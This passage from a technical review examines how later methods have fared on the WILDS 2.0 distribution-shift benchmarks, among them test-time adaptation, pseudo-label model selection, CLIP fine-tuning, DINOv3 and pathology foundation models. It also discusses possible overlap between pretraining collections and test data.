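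For iWildCam, Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 of the 243 source cameras. At test time, LADDER grouped the photographs by camera and computed separate weights for each location. Its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 42.3% for ERM, but its macro F1 was only 11.6, compared with 11.2 for ERM. The best macro F1 in the comparison was 14.7, for ARM-CML, an older method that also uses the test images. All of these macro F1 scores are less than half of the original ERM's 32.2. Training on fewer cameras with a different loss made this a different problem from the one in WILDS 2.0, so neither the gain nor the low scores are strong evidence about the 2021 finding.

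Using test images is legitimate in some applications. For example, a laboratory that has to classify a whole archive can adapt the model to all of it first. But the resulting score measures something different from a WILDS 2.0 score. Unlike the released unlabeled data, the test images show the test cameras on iWildCam, have the right class mix on Camelyon17 and cover the Australian fields on GlobalWheat. A method that adapts to them therefore avoids several of the difficulties that may have caused the original failures. Its result can also change with the size and composition of the group of images it receives.

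### Choosing when to stop with unlabeled images

Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, also departed from the benchmark's rules, although they did not score their models on the images they adapted to. They used unlabeled data to select a model rather than to train it, a use Sagawa and colleagues had suggested.

In their Camelyon17 experiment, a network called DINOv2, which had learned from a large collection of unlabeled images, trained on about 300,000 labeled images from the first three hospitals. The question was after which pass over the data to stop. A second model, trained on about 34,000 other labeled images from the same hospitals, gave each of some 42,000 images from the fifth hospital a probability of tumor $\tilde{y}_i$. The researchers then scored each candidate model by how well its own probabilities $p_i$ matched these:

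$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\tilde{y}_i \log p_i + (1-\tilde{y}_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Weill and Wang kept the candidate with the lowest value. Unlike the self-training methods in WILDS 2.0, their procedure doesn't turn a probability of 62% into the label "tumor". They argue that converting it would discard uncertainty information that the comparison needs.

They evaluated the chosen models on another 42,000 images from the fifth hospital. The two sets together are about the size of the benchmark's labeled test set, so they appear to be two parts of it. If so, the selection images had the same half-and-half class mix as the test images, and some may have come from the same slides. The released unlabeled images have a different class mix and come from different slides.

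The table lists the log-loss, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to the correct answer and very high when it assigns that answer a probability near zero.

| Way of choosing when to stop | Passes over the data in three runs | Average log-loss at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images from the training hospitals | 8, 18, 21 | 2.09 |
| Pseudo-labels for the fifth hospital | 1, 2, 13 | 0.82 |
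| True labels for the fifth hospital | 1, 5, 2 | 0.43 |

Selection with pseudo-labels beat selection on the training hospitals in all three runs. But even the selected models had a higher log-loss than the 0.69 a model would get by answering 50% for every image, so they gave some confident wrong answers. Their accuracy was not necessarily low, because a few very confident errors can raise the log-loss a lot. The paper reports no accuracy for this experiment, and the scores can't be compared with those of the other studies.

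The baseline is also weaker than the one in WILDS 2.0 because Weill and Wang did not use the fourth hospital, whose labeled images Sagawa and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. Weill and Wang's result shows that unlabeled images from the target hospital can be a better guide than labeled images from the training hospitals. They did not test whether the unlabeled images are also a better guide than labeled images from a hospital that is neither a training hospital nor the target. They point out that their theory does not cover the experiment, because the theory assumes that the relation between image and diagnosis is the same at every hospital.

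### How the 2021 finding has held up on each dataset

| Dataset | Later evidence | Effect on the 2021 finding |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | SwAV again at 91.4%, ICON at 93.8%, Connect Later at 94.9% | Gain from unlabeled data confirmed, but much smaller next to stain augmentation |
| FMoW | LADDER level with ERM in the worst region, without the released data | Noisy Student's gain not re-tested |
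| iWildCam | FixMatch and Okapi below ERM with a ResNet, above it with ConvNeXt | Narrowed to the older type of network |
| PovertyMap | Okapi level with ERM, FixMatch level or far below | Confirmed that there is no clear gain |
| CivilComments | Okapi 1.2 points above ERM, within the noise | Confirmed |
| GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA, Amazon | None from the re-runs by Bartlett, Qu, Jiang or Weill and their co-authors | Not re-tested there |

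The finding has changed most on iWildCam. Sagawa and colleagues suggested that the unlabeled photographs might be too different from the labeled ones to help. The ConvNeXt results count against this, because the same photographs helped with a different network. But targeted augmentation improved performance at least as much without them, so a conservation group with limited time might do better to start with augmentation.

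On Camelyon17, the later studies also found that pretraining on images from the test hospital works well. None of them re-ran Pseudo-Label or FixMatch, the methods that failed there, with another network. The large drops in performance with those two methods may depend on the network, as FixMatch's drop did on iWildCam.

Of the two datasets with gains, FMoW has the weaker support from later work, because Noisy Student's lead there is still supported only by the original runs.

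GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon received the least attention. The main exception is ICON, which Yue and colleagues presented as an improvement on WILDS 2.0 generally, though Qu and Xie's comparison includes it only for the tumor and wildlife images. Okapi needs no augmentation, so it could in principle run on molecules and reviews. Bartlett and colleagues name object detection as a next step but did not try Okapi on GlobalWheat. The lack of work on molecules matters most, because the original performance losses were clearest there and a method like Okapi could test some of the proposed explanations.

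## Results from models pretrained on much larger data

Most of the networks described so far started from ImageNet weights or from a compact language model. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues judged that this kind of broad pretraining, on data unrelated to the task, was not enough for WILDS, because many of their models had it and still did poorly out of distribution. They thought it might help in combination with other techniques, and suggested using broad and curated unlabeled data together. Researchers have since tested models pretrained on far larger collections, which score well above the 2021 results on three of the image datasets.

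### Image-text models on wildlife and satellite images

CLIP, an OpenAI model, was trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and its training makes the lists of matching pairs similar. CLIP can therefore classify an image without labeled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". This method, called zero-shot classification, works badly on WILDS. In *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the smaller CLIP model tested had a macro F1 of 11.0 at iWildCam's new cameras and an accuracy of 18.7% in FMoW's worst region.

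CLIP therefore needed further training (fine-tuning) on the labeled images. The usual way is to train its image network with the same loss as in ERM. Goyal and colleagues instead continued CLIP's original training, with the class name as the text. For a batch of *B* images with vectors $v_i$ and texts with vectors $t_i$, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_j \exp(v_i \cdot t_j)} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot t_i)}$$

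The first sum is small when each image is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when each text is closest to its own image. The researchers call the method FLYP. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and entries from the WILDS leaderboard. A ViT, or vision transformer, is a network that cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate. The L size is larger than B.

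| Network | Training on the labeled images | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks (2021) | ERM | 47.0 | 32.2 | 34.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B | None (zero-shot) | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B | Linear classifier on fixed features | 44.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B | FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| PNASNet | ERM | 52.8 | 38.5 | – |
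| ViT-L | ERM | 55.8 | 41.4 | – |
| ViT-L | Model Soups | 57.6 | 43.3 | – |
| CLIP ViT-L | FLYP, averaged with the zero-shot weights | 59.9 | 46.0 | – |

(iWildCam scores are macro F1, and FMoW scores are worst-region accuracy in percent. Model Soups combines more than 70 fine-tuned models.)

On iWildCam, network size mattered more than the fine-tuning method. With ViT-B, FLYP scored 0.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, a difference smaller than its 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points. The ViT-L trained with ERM scored 6.4 points higher than the fine-tuned ViT-B.

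In *AutoFT* (2024), Choi and colleagues learned the training objective instead of fixing it in advance. With CLIP ViT-L, they beat FLYP by 6.0 points on iWildCam and the previous best result on FMoW by 1.5 points. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), a study of adapting pretrained image models, Gardès, Yi and colleagues give the resulting scores as 52.0 on iWildCam and 51.8 on FMoW.

The gap between familiar and new cameras barely narrowed as the iWildCam scores in the table rose. It was 14.8 points for the original network, 14.4 for ViT-L with ERM, 14.3 for Model Soups and 13.9 for FLYP. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) reports a similar pattern in preliminary experiments. In its plot of OOD against ID scores on iWildCam, fine-tuned CLIP models fell on the same straight line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, and changing CLIP's training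 data only moved them along it. Larger pretrained models thus seem to recognize animals better on both familiar and new cameras, without being especially good at handling new ones.

### Separating the network from its pretraining

The rise from 32.2 to 46.0 on iWildCam does not measure the effect of pretraining data alone, because the type and size of the network, the image size, the fine-tuning method and the rule for choosing settings also changed. Goyal and colleagues chose their settings on images from the training cameras, while Sagawa and colleagues used images from separate validation cameras.

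A cleaner comparison keeps the network the same and changes only its pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) describes such a comparison, using one type of vision transformer pretrained on either 1.3 million or 14.2 million ImageNet images. Experiments by Gardès and colleagues allow a similar comparison for ViT-L, which has about 306 million parameters.

| Starting point of the ViT-L | Training on the labeled images | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
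|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Whole network | 10.1 | 24.3 |
| DINOv3 | Whole network | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DINOv3 | Small classifier on frozen features | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| SigLIP2 | Small classifier on frozen features | 11.3 | 30.0 |

The network trained from random weights reached 93% accuracy on the iWildCam training photographs, but its macro F1 at new cameras stayed near 10. The 2021 network, which was smaller but pretrained on ImageNet, scored 32.2, so a large network alone was no advantage.

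DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without captions or labels, while SigLIP2 learned from images with text. Their scores on iWildCam differ by 40 points for networks of the same size. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because Gardès and colleagues tested SigLIP2 with the settings they had used for DINOv3, and because the smaller CLIP model reached 31.1 with a linear classifier in experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

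With DINOv3, training only a small classifier on frozen features beat training the whole network by 8.0 points on iWildCam and 4.5 on FMoW. Gardès and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning can erase much of a pretrained model's generality. Training the whole image network worked better for CLIP ViT-B, so the best procedure depends on the pretrained model.

Frozen DINOv3 scored 19.2 points above the 2021 ERM result on iWildCam and also beat fully-labeled ERM, which scored 44.0. On FMoW, it scored 45.0, which is 10.2 points above plain ERM but 13.7 points below fully-labeled ERM's 58.7. The 2021 judgment about broad pretraining no longer holds for iWildCam and holds only partly for FMoW.

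*ExPLoRA* (Khanna, Irgau and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher FMoW figure, 79.3%, but this is average accuracy on the validation set of the original FMoW collection. It is not a WILDS score because it does not measure accuracy on later years in the worst region.

### Pathology models on the tumor images

Models pretrained on large numbers of tissue images have the highest scores on Camelyon17. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17*, a web page that tracks benchmark scores, lists eight of them. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumor and normal images. This should be almost the same as ordinary accuracy here, since half of the 85,054 test images show tumor.

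| Pathology model | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| UNI | 98.3 |
| MR-PLIP | 97.5 |
| Virchow | 97.1 |
| CTransPath | 96.0 |
| REMEDIS | 92.6 |
| CONCH | 91.1 |
| CHIEF | 90.1 |
| QuiltNet | 86.1 |

If its score is right, UNI misclassified 1.7% of the images, compared with 5.1% for Connect Later, which combined SwAV with targeted augmentation. CONCH, CHIEF and QuiltNet were also pretrained on tissue images, but all three scored below the 91.4% that SwAV reached in 2021 with the benchmark's own unlabeled images.

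These numbers are weaker evidence than the scores above because they come from a tracker and have no standard deviations. The tracker dates all eight to April 2025, which suggests that they come from a single comparison. If so, their ranking relative to each other is more reliable than a comparison of any of them with SwAV or Connect Later.

### Possible overlap between pretraining and test data

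All WILDS datasets come from public sources, so a large pretraining collection may contain some of the test images. Overlap matters most when the label appears with the image. For example, an image-text model could learn the answer from a web page that shows a camera-trap photograph with a caption naming the animal. CLIP's low zero-shot scores make it unlikely that the tested version had memorized many WILDS images with the right labels, but they are not evidence about other models.

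DINOv3 learned from images alone, so any copies of the test photographs in its training data could not have taught it the species. It could still have learned the backgrounds at the test cameras from them, as it could from unlabeled target data, except that these would be the test images themselves. The same applies to any pathology model pretrained on the public Camelyon17 slides, and Wizwand does not report whether any of the eight were.

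A pretraining collection can also resemble a benchmark without containing copies of it. Gardès and colleagues describe iWildCam as unusually close to the images DINOv3 learned from, and found that long additional training on iWildCam degraded the model's features. Khanna and colleagues make a similar point about DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, whose pretraining images already included many animals. Gardès and colleagues report no search for WILDS images in DINOv3's collection, so it is unclear how much of the gain on iWildCam would carry over to photographs that are neither in that collection nor similar to images in it.

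Overlap could be more serious for the text datasets. Online shops show a product review next to its star rating, so a language model pretrained on web pages may have been trained on an Amazon test example together with its label. A large language model's higher score on that dataset could come from a better understanding of reviews or from exposure to the test labels. The risk is smaller on CivilComments because the crowdworkers' toxicity labels did not appear beside the comments.

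Searching the pretraining data for exact and near copies of test examples, then scoring the models again without the matching test examples, would address the problem directly. The pretraining data could still include other photographs from the test cameras and other tissue from the test slides.

### Unlabeled images on top of broad pretraining

Khanna and colleagues carried out the combination that Sagawa and colleagues had suggested. They started from DINOv2, or from MAE, a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, and continued the same self-supervised training on images from the new field. They retrained one of the network's blocks in full. In the others they mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a table of weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

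$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and a rank of 32, *B* and *A* have 65,536 numbers in total, a sixteenth as many as the original table. This limits both the resources needed for training and the risk of losing what the model has learned. The researchers then trained on the labeled data, either with a linear classifier on frozen features or with LoRA again. Gardès and colleagues ran a similar additional stage on DINOv3 but retrained the whole network during that stage. The next table gives results from both papers.

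| Dataset and metric | Starting model and labeled training | Images for the additional stage | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | DINOv2, linear classifier | WILDS 2.0, training hospitals | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | DINOv2, LoRA | WILDS 2.0, training hospitals | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | MAE, LoRA | WILDS 2.0, training hospitals | 92.1 | 92.2 |
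| iWildCam, accuracy | DINOv2, linear classifier | Training set without labels | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | DINOv2, LoRA | Training set without labels | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | DINOv3, small classifier | Training set without labels | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | DINOv3, small classifier | Training set without labels | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| GlobalWheat, average precision | DINOv2, object detector | Training set without labels | 52.1 | 54.5 |
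| GlobalWheat, average precision | MAE, object detector | Training set without labels | 53.8 | 51.6 |

Only the Camelyon17 rows use the unlabeled data from WILDS 2.0. Adding that data raised DINOv2's result by a little over one point and MAE's by almost nothing, whereas SwAV gained 9.4 points over ERM in the original study. DINOv2 had already reached 93.3% without any additional tissue images, so it had much less room to improve. Training the linear classifier took 10 hours of processor time, and the additional stage took another 90.

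The gain was small, but the unlabeled images in these rows came from the training hospitals, and images from the test hospital might give a larger one. Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy on the validation set, not at the test hospital, and list no standard deviations, so their scores are not comparable with the 94.9% of Connect Later.

On iWildCam, Khanna and colleagues tried the 819,120 unlabeled photographs from extra cameras, but used the 129,809 photographs in the training set instead because those worked better. The main text reports this ranking without scores. It is the most direct evidence on combining the released wildlife photographs with a large pretrained model, and it is unfavourable. The unlabeled photographs had helped FixMatch and Okapi with a newer network of about the original size, so the result may depend on how a method uses them.

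Gardès and colleagues also ran DANN and CORAL on DINOv3, using unlabeled images from the test set itself. On FMoW, DANN scored 46.2 and CORAL 45.9, against 40.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On iWildCam, both scored 38.5, against 43.4. Both methods beat fine-tuning on FMoW and trailed it on iWildCam at all three penalty weights they tried. On FMoW, however, Group DRO reached 46.4 without unlabeled data, and frozen DINOv3 with a small classifier reached 45.0, so DANN and CORAL may have done little more than recover what fine-tuning had lost.

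### Metadata as a substitute for labels

Gardès and colleagues also tested the use of metadata, which Sagawa and colleagues had left to later work. Their method, FINO, adds metadata to the self-supervised stage on DINOv3. For a category such as the subregion of the world, FINO keeps one average feature vector $p_n$ for each possible value *n*. For an image with feature vector *z* and true value *m*, the additional loss is

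$$L_{\text{meta}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot p_m/\tau)}{\sum_n \exp(z \cdot p_n/\tau)}$$

All the vectors have length 1, and $\tau$ is 0.023. The loss is small when the image is closer to the average of its own subregion than to the averages of the others. For metadata that the model should ignore, FINO reverses the update to the image network, as DANN does, so that the features contain less information about that metadata. For a quantity such as the time of day, FINO replaces the loss with the squared error of a small network's prediction.

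On FMoW, the researchers encouraged the model to represent the subregion and ignore the year. Worst-region accuracy rose from 48.4% with self-supervised training alone to 53.3% (standard deviation 0.8 over five runs). On iWildCam, they made the model ignore the time of day, and macro F1 rose from 50.0 to 52.9, only 1.5 points above frozen DINOv3 without any additional stage.

The larger FMoW gain came from the 76,863 images of the labeled training set. Gardès and colleagues used none of the 340,469 unlabeled satellite images in WILDS 2.0, although these also come with years and regions. Information about which differences between images to ignore helped more than self-supervised training on the images alone, which had added 3.4 points. The shift still reduced FINO's worst-region accuracy, which was 72.1% on ID images and 18.8 points lower on later years.

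FINO also depends on labels more than its description suggests. It adapts the network without them, but the researchers chose which metadata to encourage or suppress partly by performance on labeled OOD validation data. Encouraging all 13 kinds of FMoW metadata gave 48.4% accuracy, the same as self-supervised training without metadata. On iWildCam, encouraging all four kinds gave a score of 52.7, almost as good as the version with selected metadata.

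SigLIP2 also benefited from unlabeled images. Self-supervised training raised its macro F1 on iWildCam from 11.3 to 16.9, and metadata raised it to 21.4. On FMoW, the corresponding scores were 30.0, 35.1 and 36.8. Unlabeled images helped this weaker starting model more than they helped DINOv3, but its final iWildCam score was still about 11 points below the original ERM network's.
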